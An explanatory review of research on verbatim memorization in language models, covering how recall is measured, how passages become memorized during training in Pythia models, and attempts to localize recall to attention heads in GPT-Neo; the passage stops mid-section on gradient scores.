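# Verbatim memorization in language models: dedicated components or general machinery

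## Verbatim memorization and the two explanations of it

Verbatim memorization is a language model's ability to continue a passage of its training text word for word when given the beginning. GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model that EleutherAI trained on a public collection of text and code called the Pile, does this with a newsletter sign-up form. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave the model fifty tokens (words or pieces of words) that begin "headlines out of Washington never seem to slow" and stop mid-sentence at "promotional offers via email from". The model produced the next fifty tokens exactly as they appear in the Pile, including the name of TIME magazine, "You can unsubscribe at any time" and a notice about reCAPTCHA. The prompt doesn't name the magazine, so the name must have come from the model's weights, the numbers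 that training adjusts.

Some models can also recite much of a novel. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave commercial models from 2025 the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Without any attempt to get around safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, though most of the experiments across eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. They expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether developers can remove a passage from a trained model.

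Recall is also very uneven, which is easy to miss in averages. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models memorize little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, memorized about 0.6% of sequences drawn at random from a corpus of pirated books, but effectively all of Orwell's *1984*.

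### How researchers measure recall

The usual test splits a training passage into a prefix, which the researcher gives to the model, and a continuation, which is the text that follows it in the training data. The model extends the prefix by greedy decoding, which means it picks the most likely next token at every step. A sequence is *k*-extractable if the model, given the first *k* tokens, reproduces the next *k* exactly. Common choices of *k* are 32 and 50. A larger *k* requires the model to reproduce more text but also gives it a longer prefix, so counts at different values of *k* are hard to compare.

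Exact match length, the number of tokens the model gets right before its first error, is a finer measure. Stoehr and colleagues computed it for 13,450 passages of 100 tokens each, using the first half of each passage as the prefix. GPT-Neo 125M reached the maximum of 50 on 442 passages and scored ten or less on 12,422, leaving fewer than 600 in between. A yes-or-no verdict on each passage therefore loses little information for an undamaged model, but it loses more for a damaged one.

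Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each actual token after reading the ones before it. The quantity inside the exponential is the loss, the number that training pushes down. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Stoehr and colleagues list a loss of 1.074 for the newsletter passage, which converts to a perplexity of about 2.9. For comparison, GPT-2-XL, a larger model from OpenAI, scores 10.08 on a standard benchmark of Wikipedia text, according to Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*.

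Researchers take unusually low perplexity on a passage as a sign that the model may have memorized it. They also measure perplexity on ordinary text to check whether a model still works after they modify it.

### Three ways to get a passage right

Word-for-word output can come about for quite different reasons. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted every 32-extractable sequence of the Pythia models, a family of open models that share one training set and one training order. Their rules are simple:

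- Recitation covers text that the training data repeats often, with a cut-off of six or more copies. Software licences, Bible verses and web-page boilerplate dominate here.
- Reconstruction covers text with an obvious pattern, either a short unit that repeats or a series of numbers that counts up. A model can complete such a sequence without ever having seen it.
- Recollection covers everything else: text that is rare in the training data, has no such pattern, and still comes out exactly.

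Recitation accounts for most memorized sequences at every model size. Recollection grows fastest, from 4.49% of memorized sequences in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) still use this scheme in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They keep the same cut-off between recited and recollected text and discard the patterned sequences before their analysis.

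The boundaries between the categories are less sharp than the rules suggest. Much of the text classified as recollection is legal or liturgical, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that it consists of small variants of texts the model saw many times. Some of it may not be memorized at all. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) examines sequences that a Pythia model recites although they are rare in its training data. A Stanford AI Lab post on that work gives the example of a list of medical abbreviations that occurs once in the Pile. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completes the list perfectly, but so does a snapshot of the same model saved before training reached it. The list counts as memorized under the *k*-extractable definition, even though the model could already predict it before training on it.

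This matters for any attempt to find where recall happens. If a researcher switches off a component that handles repeating patterns in general, the number of extractable sequences will fall even though all the stored passages remain in the model.

Legal writing uses some of the same words differently. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) place memorization in the model and extraction in its output. They use "reconstruction" to mean getting a near-exact copy of training text out of the model by any means. A patterned sequence that was not in the training data would not count as reconstruction, since there is no training text to recover.

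### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron). GPT-Neo 125M has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

For each token position the network keeps a running state, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream. The first layer receives a state that encodes little more than the token itself. Every head and every MLP reads the stream and adds its own output to it, so the state after layer $\ell$ is

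$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell,$$

with $a_{\ell,h}$ the output of head *h* and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP. After the last layer the network turns the state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and copies a weighted mix of "values" from those positions. In the sign-up form, a head at the final word "from" could copy information about "Washington" or "Subscribe". An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the state into a larger set of intermediate numbers, called neurons, and compresses the result back into the stream. MLPs hold many of the model's weights.

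Researchers use three main tools to connect these parts to recall. Gradients require the least computation. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss on a text would change if that weight changed slightly, so a large gradient marks a weight that strongly affects the loss on that text. Gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes, and a weight with a large gradient does not necessarily store the passage.

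Ablation is cruder and more direct. The researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and observes what the model can no longer do. Ablating one head deletes one term from the sum in the equation above. Later layers may never have received a value of zero from that component in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the component's contribution. Using the average reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

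An interchange intervention replaces one internal activation with the value that the model computes on a different input, or that another model computes on the same input. The output depended on information in the replaced activation if a memorized token changes, but not if the output stays the same.

### Two explanations

Researchers in this literature agree that a recited passage is somewhere in the model's weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann, as quoted by Cooper and colleagues, write, "There is nowhere else it could be." The dispute is over whether the weights that hold the passage can be separated from the weights that do everything else.

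Huang, Yang and Potts describe two positions in their introduction. The first is that some weights or mechanisms are dedicated to recalling memorized text. They trace this view to studies that localize memorization in a few neurons, by Chang and colleagues in language models and by Maini and colleagues in image classifiers. They also trace it to the GPT-Neo study, in which Stoehr and colleagues single out one attention head in a low layer. Stoehr and colleagues hold a milder version of the view, since they write that recall is spread over several layers and components. If the first position is right, disabling the few components responsible should remove the memorized passages and leave the model otherwise working as before.

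The other view, which Huang and colleagues defend, is that the model rebuilds a memorized passage with features it learned from general language modeling. This is usually called entanglement, because recall and general ability use the same weights, so damaging one damages the other. If this view is right, attempts to remove a memorized passage should either fail or make the model worse. Better models should memorize more, because they have better machinery for rebuilding passages. Ordinary prose should be easier to memorize than the same words in random order. An otherwise identical model trained without the passage should already contain most of what recall needs. Huang and colleagues were able to check this last prediction by continuing the training of Pythia models with and without chosen passages inserted.

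The two explanations could both be partly right. In the sign-up form, any competent language model will predict "time" after "You can unsubscribe at any", even if it has never seen the form. "TIME" after "via email from" is harder to predict, because the prompt leaves open which of many publishers is meant. A model might store a handful of such tokens in a small set of weights and predict the rest in the ordinary way. Dedicated components would then explain those tokens but not the rest of the passage. Small models and models several hundred times their size may also memorize differently, and most detailed studies of model internals so far have used small ones.

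### What would count as a dedicated component

A dedicated component is a head, neuron or set of weights that is necessary for recall and does little else. A component must pass three tests to count as dedicated.

If a model relies on a dedicated component to recall a passage verbatim, ablating that component should stop the model from producing the passage. This is the easiest test to run but the weakest on its own, because almost any sufficiently severe damage to the model will also stop recall.

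**Little else fails.** An intervention that stops recitation must also be tested for damage to the model's other abilities, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro show why most clearly. As a control for their main experiment, they zeroed 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 attention heads, picked at random, and averaged the results over five such choices. The number of memorized sequences the model could still recite at *k* = 32 fell from 5,540 to 330. But perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.08 to 146.82, so the model had lost most of its general ability to predict text, which the recitation count alone would not have revealed.

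Whether an intervention has little effect on the model's other abilities remains a matter of judgment. Average perplexity on one benchmark can stay flat while the model loses a skill that the benchmark barely uses. A stricter control compares the effect on memorized passages with the effect on unmemorized text that was equally easy to predict before the intervention. Without this control, an intervention that makes the model less confident on all text could be mistaken for one that targets memorization. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave that comparison to future work.

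**The text does not come back under other prompts.** Disabling a component may only break the link between one prefix and the passage. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 125M after applying unlearning methods, which change a trained model to stop it from reproducing chosen text. They changed where the prompt ended or replaced single words with similar ones. After unlearning with the two methods that work by further training, 22% of the passages were still fully extractable with the original prompts and 56% with the altered prompts.

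The Stanford AI Lab's post gives an example of this. Given the first three lines of Shakespeare's first sonnet, an unlearned model continued with unrelated sentences. When the prompt ran several lines further into the poem, the model resumed at "flame with self-substantial fuel" and continued correctly.

The 22% figure comes from one prompt per passage, while the 56% figure takes the best result among roughly a thousand variants. The extra attempts alone would produce some increase, so the two figures are not a fair comparison of prompt types. Taking the best result is still the right way to test whether the text remains in the model, because a single success shows that it does.

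### Why exact-match counts mislead

Most removal studies report how many passages the model still recites perfectly. When the model is damaged, changes in this count are easy to misread, because a single wrong token makes the whole passage count as a failure.

Suppose an intervention leaves each token of a memorized passage 95% likely to come out right, given that the ones before it did. Suppose also that the tokens succeed or fail independently of one another. Then a 50-token continuation survives intact with probability 0.95⁵⁰, about 8%, and a 32-token one with probability 0.95³², about 19%. A paper could report that it eliminated 92% of memorized passages from a model that still gets 19 tokens out of 20. The same arithmetic for other values:

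| Chance that each token is right | 16 tokens intact | 32 tokens intact | 50 tokens intact | Average exact match length, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 72% | 61% | 39 |
| 95% | 44% | 19% | 8% | 18 |
| 90% | 19% | 3% | 0.5% | 9 |

Conversely, if a model still reproduces a tenth of the 50-token passages verbatim after some treatment, the accuracy per token that would produce this is 0.1 to the power 1/50, or about 95.5%.

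These figures illustrate the effect but are not estimates for any real model, since real tokens are not independent. If damage destroys some passages and leaves others untouched, 95% accuracy per token could go with 95% of passages intact, and the count of intact passages would be a fair summary. Unevenness within a passage has the opposite effect. If 45 of the 50 tokens are certain to be correct and the other five each have a 50% chance, average accuracy is still 95%, but the passage stays intact only about 3% of the time. The count alone cannot distinguish these cases, though exact match length and the share of correct tokens together partly can.

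A similar gap appears during training. Eichin and colleagues followed sequences that Pythia-1B would eventually recite. By step 10,000, early in training, the model's top choice on these sequences was the correct next token more than 80% of the time. Halfway through training, only about half of the sequences were 32-extractable.

Greedy decoding also undercounts because a model in ordinary use samples its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it can produce a passage on some attempts even if greedy decoding does not. Cooper and colleagues therefore multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens, which gives the chance of producing the whole continuation in one attempt, and count a passage as extracted if that chance is at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it may seem. Even if every token had a 90% chance, the chance of getting 50 in a row would be only about 0.5%,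 and it is normally far smaller on text that a model has not seen. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper, Lemley, De Sa and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that greedy decoding extracts 7.24% of sequences and the probability-based measure 20.91%.

Even counts based on greedy decoding are not fully reproducible. Eichin and colleagues took sequences from the public list of 32-extractable Pythia text and could not reproduce 10% to 20% of them on unmodified models. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, and they attributed the failures to small numerical differences in hardware and software.

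## How a passage becomes memorized during training

A model may recite a software licence because the licence appears thousands of times in the training data, because its wording is easy to predict, or because the model is large enough to retain text that a smaller one would not. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble* that these causes are hard to separate by studying finished models.

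Huang and colleagues insert new passages into a training run and compare the resulting model with one trained without them. Eichin and colleagues start from passages that a model reproduces verbatim and calculate how each part of a training update changes the model's predictions of them.

### The injection method

Huang and colleagues run their injection experiments on the Pythia models. These models suit such experiments because their public release includes the training data in its original order and many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at set points in training).

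1. They take a checkpoint, for example the one at step 80,000. A step is one update of the weights, computed from one batch of text.
2. They rebuild the state of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Pythia's optimizer, AdamW, keeps running averages of recent gradients, and the public checkpoints leave these out. Training on about a million examples from an earlier checkpoint produces usable averages. With an empty optimizer, the first few batches would change the model too much.
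3. They continue training two copies of the checkpoint on the same data in the same order. In the data for the treatment model, a new passage replaces one of the original examples at a fixed interval. The control model reads the original data unchanged.
4. They prompt the treatment model with pieces of the new passage and record how far it continues correctly.

The control model approximates what the treatment model would have been without the passage. The researcher can then separately vary the size of the model, how long it had already trained, the wording of the passage, or how often the passage appears.

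Huang and colleagues needed passages that were new to the model, so they collected 100, each 256 tokens long, from material published after 2020, the year collection of the Pile ended. The passages came from Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, novels and code in three recent programming languages, and none shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. A second set of 100 contained the same tokens in random order.

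To choose a realistic frequency, they first measured how often memorized text occurs in the Pile. Of a million sequences drawn at random, Pythia 6.9B could recite about 9,000 for at least 32 tokens. They took 2,500 of these and counted how often a 16-token snippet from each occurred in a sample of ten million training sequences. The median snippet occurred about four times per 100,000 sequences for text that the 160-million-parameter model had memorized, and about nine times per million for text that the 6.9B model had memorized. The deduplicated Pile has about 98 million sequences, so these rates come to roughly 3,900 and 880 occurrences. Both numbers are upper limits on the copies of a full passage, because a 16-token snippet can also occur in other texts. The main experiments inserted each passage once every 50,000 or 10,000 examples.

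The researchers measured success by prompting the model with 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from every part of a passage and recording the longest exact match among the continuations. They excluded prompts that contained the first eight tokens of the answer, since the model could copy those tokens from the prompt. Taking the longest match over many prompts gives higher lengths than using one fixed prefix.

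To fit on one graphics processor, the main experiments used 256-token examples, in batches of 128 for the small model and 40 for the 2.8B model. Pythia's original training used 2,048-token examples in batches of 1,024. Absolute numbers, such as lengths in tokens, are therefore a less reliable guide to real training than comparisons between the two copies of a model, which shared the reduced settings.

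### Better models memorize longer stretches

Huang and colleagues continued training the 160M and 2.8B models from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. For each model size, they kept the learning rate (which scales the size of each update) the same across checkpoints, so mainly the starting weights differed. Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches of the same new passages. The 2.8B model also memorized longer stretches than the 160M model, though it was trained on each passage 20 times and the smaller model 40 times.

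Their explanation draws on compression. When a model already predicts ordinary text well, training has to store less additional information in the weights to memorize a passage. Specifying 50 tokens takes about 332 bits at a perplexity of 100 and about 166 bits at a perplexity of 10.

On average, the models memorized shuffled passages less well than ordinary ones at every checkpoint except the 2.8B model's at step 10,000. The gap narrowed when passages appeared once every 10,000 examples, especially in the 160M model. These results mostly count against the rival idea that strange sequences are easier to memorize because a rare combination of tokens gives the model a unique cue for what comes next.

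Later checkpoints were also better at memorizing the shuffled passages. Skill at predicting English grammar is of little use for random tokens, so some of the improvement must come from a general ability to store arbitrary strings. Huang and colleagues suggest that models learn this ability from web addresses, identification codes and the digits of π. It might still use the same weights as ordinary prediction, and the behavioural results can't show whether it does. They do support the view that predictable text is easier to memorize.

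Huang and colleagues also froze parts of the 160M model during the injection. When only the MLPs could change, the model still memorized 40 tokens on average at the higher insertion frequency, about 80% as many as with all its weights trainable. At the lower frequency, the model could not memorize a passage with only its MLPs or only its attention heads trainable. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization requires changes to the MLPs but can largely reuse attention patterns learned from ordinary text. Capacity is a confound, since MLPs hold 35% of Pythia's weights and attention heads 17%.

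Wei and colleagues trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, starting from scratch rather than from a half-trained model. They randomly assigned passages to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. At the same number of copies, the 8B model memorized more than the 1B model. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion, because the same number of copies made up a smaller share of the data.

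Their results also depend on how memorization is measured. For Wikipedia passages, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss after 4 copies, but its word-for-word recall began to differ from that on uninserted passages only at 16 copies.

Memorization also depended on when the inserted texts appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues confined them to the first quarter, the final 1B model had not memorized them. The model memorized more when the texts appeared only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread over the whole run. The model is better by the time it sees a late passage, and it also has less time to forget it. The injection experiments isolate the first effect, and the forgetting of early passages is strong evidence for the second.

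### What one exposure leaves behind

Repetition matters because much of what a model learns from a single batch is temporary. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tracked individual batches. The probability the model assigned to a batch jumped immediately after training on it, but the model then lost a significant part of that gain.

To test single exposure, Huang and colleagues trained the 2.8B and 6.9B models for 200 steps from step 80,000, with one new passage in the first batch, and measured recall every ten steps. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. The delay is probably due to the optimizer's momentum, which carries earlier gradients over into later updates. At the peak, with a batch size of 128, the 6.9B model reproduced only about 12 tokens on average across 16 passages, compared with about 5 for shuffled passages.

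Several choices in this test made memorization easier than in real training. The learning rate was about twice Pythia's own at that point, and the optimizer started without any state from earlier training, which the researchers say gives early batches too much influence. The batch was also small, at 128 examples of 224 tokens. The passage made up about 0.8% of it, roughly 73 times its share of a real Pythia batch of about two million tokens. Recall fell as the batch grew from 8 to 32 to 128 examples, so the model would probably memorize fewer than 12 tokens from a single exposure in pre-training (the first phase of training, on general text).

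For repeated passages, batch size can have the opposite effect. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that in 1B models with controlled repetition and a fixed compute budget, larger batches raised verbatim recall, mostly for sequences seen more than 32 times. This may be because larger batches leave fewer updates between copies, so the model has less opportunity to forget. The earlier finding concerns the strength of a single exposure, while this one concerns the combined effect of many.

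### Passages that appear to need only one exposure

Models nevertheless reproduce some sequences that occur once or twice in their training data. In the frequency count, 94% of the sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorized occurred at least once per five million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole corpus. Huang and colleagues read the remaining 6%, which would be about 150 of 2,500 sequences, and sorted them by hand.

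| Type | Share | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Fills a fixed pattern with details that the prompt usually supplies | A method in program code that returns a value, then the matching method that sets it |
| Variation | 21% | Recites a common text whose spacing, punctuation or wording differs slightly in this copy | A psalm with its verse numbers run into the text |
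| Induction | 17% | Continues a repetition or a count | Rows of numbers, each one higher than the last |
| Composition | 8% | Combines frequent phrases by a rule visible in the prompt | Names of HIV drug combinations with their abbreviations |

The list of medical abbreviations in the Stanford AI Lab post is a case of composition. Earlier checkpoints could already produce that list and the other examples, or something very close to them.

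In cases of variation, such as the psalm, the model has memorized the text, but from many slightly different copies that an exact count treats as separate texts. In the other types, which make up the remaining 79% of cases, the model mostly works the text out from the prompt and from patterns it knows. Huang and colleagues call all of these cases the "illusion of single-shot verbatim memorization", so the label covers both texts with uncounted near-copies and texts that the model can predict.

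In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers also deleted passages that only partly matched the sequences, the share fell to about 1%.

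That drop suggests that most of the surviving completions came from near copies and shorter overlaps, and few from prediction alone. But the stricter filter also removes text that could teach a template, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate these two explanations. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment in their own training run, and their 1.5B model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen them verbatim.

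### Splitting a training step into its parts

Injection experiments show how much a model memorizes under given conditions, but they don't reveal what happens within each training step. Eichin and colleagues study how a single update changes the loss on one particular passage, and which parts of the update cause that change.

An AdamW update is a sum of pieces. Every training sequence in the batch contributes one piece. Momentum contributes another, and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, contributes the last. If $\theta_s$ stands for the weights at step *s*, the change in the loss $\ell$ on a passage *x* is exactly

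$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x)=\sum_{\rho} I_s^{\rho}(x),\qquad I_s^{\rho}(x)=-\,\Phi_s(x)\cdot u_s^{\rho}.$$

Here $u_s^{\rho}$ is one piece of the update, and $\rho$ runs over all the pieces. $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones:

$$\Phi_s(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(\theta_s+t(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s);x\big)\,dt.$$

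The averaging makes the equation exact. The gradient at the starting point alone would give the correct change only for a very small step, because the gradient changes along the way. The researchers approximate the integral with 100 points on the line. The equation has a minus sign because the optimizer subtracts each piece from the weights.

Each inner product then splits into three factors:

$$I_s^{\rho}(x)=-\,\|\Phi_s(x)\|\;\|u_s^{\rho}\|\;\cos\big(\Phi_s(x),u_s^{\rho}\big).$$

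- **Sensitivity**, $\|\Phi_s(x)\|$, measures how strongly the loss on the passage reacts when the weights move.
- **Update size**, $\|u_s^{\rho}\|$, measures how far this piece of the update moves the weights.
- **Alignment**, the cosine, measures whether the piece moves the weights in a direction that helps with this passage. It runs from −1 to 1. A positive value lowers the loss, a negative value raises it, and a value near zero means that the weights change without affecting the passage.

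Suppose, for illustration, that a passage has a sensitivity of 2 and an update piece has a size of 0.01. At an alignment of 0.3, the passage's loss would fall by 0.006. At an alignment of −0.1, it would rise by 0.002, so three such updates would undo one of the first kind.

An important quantity in the study is self-alignment, the alignment between a passage's gradient and the part of the update that the passage contributes. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, self-alignment would be close to 1 for any text, because that part of the update would follow the passage's gradient. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by the recent typical size of gradients for that weight, which turns the update away from the passage's gradient. Self-alignment therefore depends on which weights a passage relies on and how heavily other text has been using them.

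### Rare and repeated passages in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues applied the decomposition to Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with most of the analysis on the 1B model. For each model they chose four groups of 32 passages, each 64 tokens long. Two groups contain recited and recollected passages. The other two are controls, which have a similar range of copy counts but which the final model doesn't recite. A filter removed patterned sequences, code and text with more than five digits.

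| Group | Copies in the training data | Final model recites it | Self-alignment in Pythia-1B | Alignment with other training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than 5 | Yes | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, then falling |
| Recollected | 5 or fewer | Yes | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Duplicated control | More than 5 | No | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| Control | 5 or fewer | No | About 0.18 | Near zero |

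The loss on recited passages diverges from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages does so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. Pythia-1B's score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, first plateaued at around step 10,000. By then the model could already predict most tokens of the memorized passages, so Eichin and colleagues infer that memorization develops alongside general language ability, and that training after about step 20,000 mostly refines and maintains existing memories.

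Self-alignment is highest in the lower layers and, among component types, in the MLPs, where it is about twice as high as in the control groups. This fits the freezing experiment, in which memorization needed the MLPs to change. The loss on memorized passages is also most sensitive to changes in the lower layers. The influence is still spread over the whole network, with peaks in some regions. Eichin and colleagues also tested these locations by ablating weights and a low-layer attention head. Recall fell in both cases, but the head mattered this much only in models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

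The alignment between updates from different text suggests that recited passages need repeating because the rest of training weakens the model's memory of them. From step 256 on, updates from ordinary training data push against these passages, mostly in layers 0 to 3, and weight decay does the same in those layers. Each new copy repairs some of the damage. Recollected passages survive without much repair because they lie in directions that other updates barely change. Both opposing forces weaken as models grow, and in the largest models weight decay slightly favours memorized passages, which would help explain why larger models need fewer copies.

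The decomposition alone can't show that a recited passage would be forgotten without its copies, because every passage in that group had copies. The timing runs by Wei and colleagues test this. In those runs, the exposures stopped after the first quarter of training, and the final model no longer had the text. It is unclear why the duplicated controls, which also appear more than five times, show no negative alignment. One possible explanation is that other text can overwrite only what the model has stored, and the model never stored these passages.

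Eichin and colleagues tested whether the measured quantities help distinguish memorized from unmemorized passages by training a linear classifier on them. At step 10,000 of Pythia-1B, a classifier using only the loss was correct on 84.4% of the 128 passages. Adding the decomposition raised this to 90.6%, or eight more passages. In the 6.9B model, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%. The combined classifier gave little weight to self-alignment and update size, so they seem to add little beyond the loss. The useful additions were sensitivity and the alignments with other data and with weight decay, which all concern forgetting.

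### What the decomposition approximates

The equation is exact for a real AdamW step, but Eichin and colleagues didn't have the real steps because the public checkpoints lack the optimizer's state, as they did for the injection experiments. The researchers left out momentum and estimated the typical gradient sizes from 256 separate training sequences. They calculate that this estimate changes the update by about 4% if gradient noise follows a bell curve, and by less than 10% if the noise is considerably heavier-tailed.

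The effect of omitting momentum is harder to assess. In AdamW with Pythia's settings, a new gradient enters the running average at one-tenth weight, and most of its effect comes in later steps. In the injection experiment, recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after an exposure. A calculation without momentum captures only a passage's immediate effect, which could matter when estimating how long the effect of a single exposure lasts.

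The updates are also simulated. At each of several dozen checkpoints, the researchers inserted their chosen passages into a batch from the end of the training data and computed one update. They did not trace the steps at which the model was actually trained on those passages. The alignment with "other training text" at a checkpoint thus comes from one batch, which stands in for thousands of steps. The simulated updates consistently lowered the loss on both memorized and control passages, so they behave like real ones in at least that respect. Eichin and colleagues say that omitting momentum and estimating gradient sizes could bias their results.

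### Whether a model can memorize a rare passage

Huang and colleagues call memorization from a single exposure an illusion, while Eichin and colleagues study passages that models recite even though they occur at most five times in the corpus. The two studies appear to conflict, but five exposures are more than one, and the model may have had more than five. By step 130,000, the model had processed about 133 million sequences from a corpus of 98 million, so it had read more than a third of the corpus twice. Some passages with five copies will therefore have come up seven or eight times, which is still far fewer than the hundreds of occurrences typical of memorized text.

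The injection test of single exposure used only 16 passages, too few to rule out rare exceptions. The 6.9B model recites about 0.9% of random Pile sequences, and 6% of those are rare. Only about one sequence in 1,900 therefore looks like single-exposure memorization, and a random sample of 16 would have less than a 1% chance of including one. The hand classification is stronger evidence that single-exposure memorization is an illusion, because it examined the apparent exceptions.

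Some of the patterns from that classification could still be present among the recollected passages. The filter that Eichin and colleagues used should remove most number sequences and code, but it wouldn't catch a psalm with altered punctuation. They count copies by exact matches of the 32-token continuation, so they miss a copy if one word in it differs. Prashanth and colleagues tested a related explanation and found that rare sequences with more near matches in spelling were no more likely to be memorized, and sometimes less likely. This weakens the simplest version of the idea that uncounted copies explain memorization, but small variants could still explain some of the memorized cases, which are a small minority of all rare text.

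A more serious doubt is that the loss on the recollected passages had already dropped below that of the controls by step 1,000, when a Pythia model has trained on about 1% of the corpus. If copies fall evenly through the data, a passage with five copies has about a 5% chance of having appeared by then, and a passage with one copy has a 1% chance. Training on the passages themselves therefore can't explain the lower loss for most of them. Either they must have been easier to predict from the start, or the model must have already trained on very similar text. The control groups match the memorized ones in number of copies but not in how predictable their text is.

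Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, reach a similar view by studying fully trained models. They trained small image-recognition networks to classify text by the attention patterns it produces in Pythia models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. Under the categories of Prashanth and colleagues, recollected text was the hardest to identify, with a score of 64.7% on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. With only three classes (unmemorized text, text that the model can largely guess from the prompt, and all other recited text), the networks scored at least 89.0% on each. They conclude that memorization from few exposures has no attention mechanism of its own. Their test covers only attention, though, and the decomposition places most of the self-alignment in the MLPs.

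If the recollected passages are mostly easy text, the near-zero alignment with other training has a simpler explanation than storage in a protected part of the network. A model that predicts a passage with its general skills would forget it only by getting worse at ordinary text, which ordinary training doesn't tend to cause. The measurements of Eichin and colleagues fit both explanations. Retraining the model without the 32 recollected passages and their near copies, as Liu and colleagues did for their own sequences, would show how many of the passages it has to store.

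## The low-layer attention head in small models

A single attention head would be the easiest kind of dedicated recall component to find, because a researcher can switch one head off and measure how much the model still recites. Stoehr and colleagues propose head L1H2 in GPT-Neo 125M as such a component, and Eichin and colleagues propose L0H0 in Pythia-1B. Both papers number layers and heads from zero, so L1H2 is the third head of the second layer and L0H0 is the first head of the first layer.

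### Changing one word of the prompt

Stoehr and colleagues first replaced one token of the prefix with a random one from the vocabulary, let the model continue, and recorded how much the exact match length fell. They repeated this for every position in the prefix.

In the newsletter sign-up form, replacing the word "email" in "Please enter a valid email address" cut the exact match length by 45 tokens, so the model got only five tokens right. The word comes about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix. Other passages also had a few distinctive words, some of them early in the prefix, that the model needed to reproduce the text.

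The averages over 50 memorized and 50 non-memorized passages look less dramatic. Replacing a late token disrupted the continuation more than replacing an early one, and recited continuations were harder to disrupt than ordinary ones. We would expect the second result if one token is clearly the most probable at each step of a recited passage, while in ordinary text the top candidates are often so close that a small change can reorder them.

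The derailed continuations were mostly sensible text. After one replacement in the sign-up form, the model generated text describing the D.C. Brief as a weekly newsletter with news from the Washington area, which matched the original's subject and genre but not its wording.

Exact match length can also overstate the damage. Another memorized passage is a sign-up form for *The Nation*, whose correct continuation begins "three actions in your inbox every week". After a replacement, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week", then reproduced the thank-you line, the subscription offer and the appeal for support from the training text. The exact match length is zero, although the model recited nearly everything after the first few words.

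Another problem is that a token drawn at random from the vocabulary is usually rare, so each replacement removes a word and also adds an odd one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the sign-up form broke because "email" was missing or because something strange had taken its place. This matters for the head that Stoehr and colleagues later describe, since it attends mostly to rare tokens.

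### Gradients for each part of the network

To find where recall happens, Stoehr and colleagues computed gradients of the loss on the last 50 tokens of each passage. They divided every layer into 50 weight matrices. Each of the 12 heads has four (query, key, value and output), and the MLP has two. A matrix's score is the largest gradient of any single weight in it:

$$s_{\ell,c}=\max_d\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\ell,c,d}}\right|,$$

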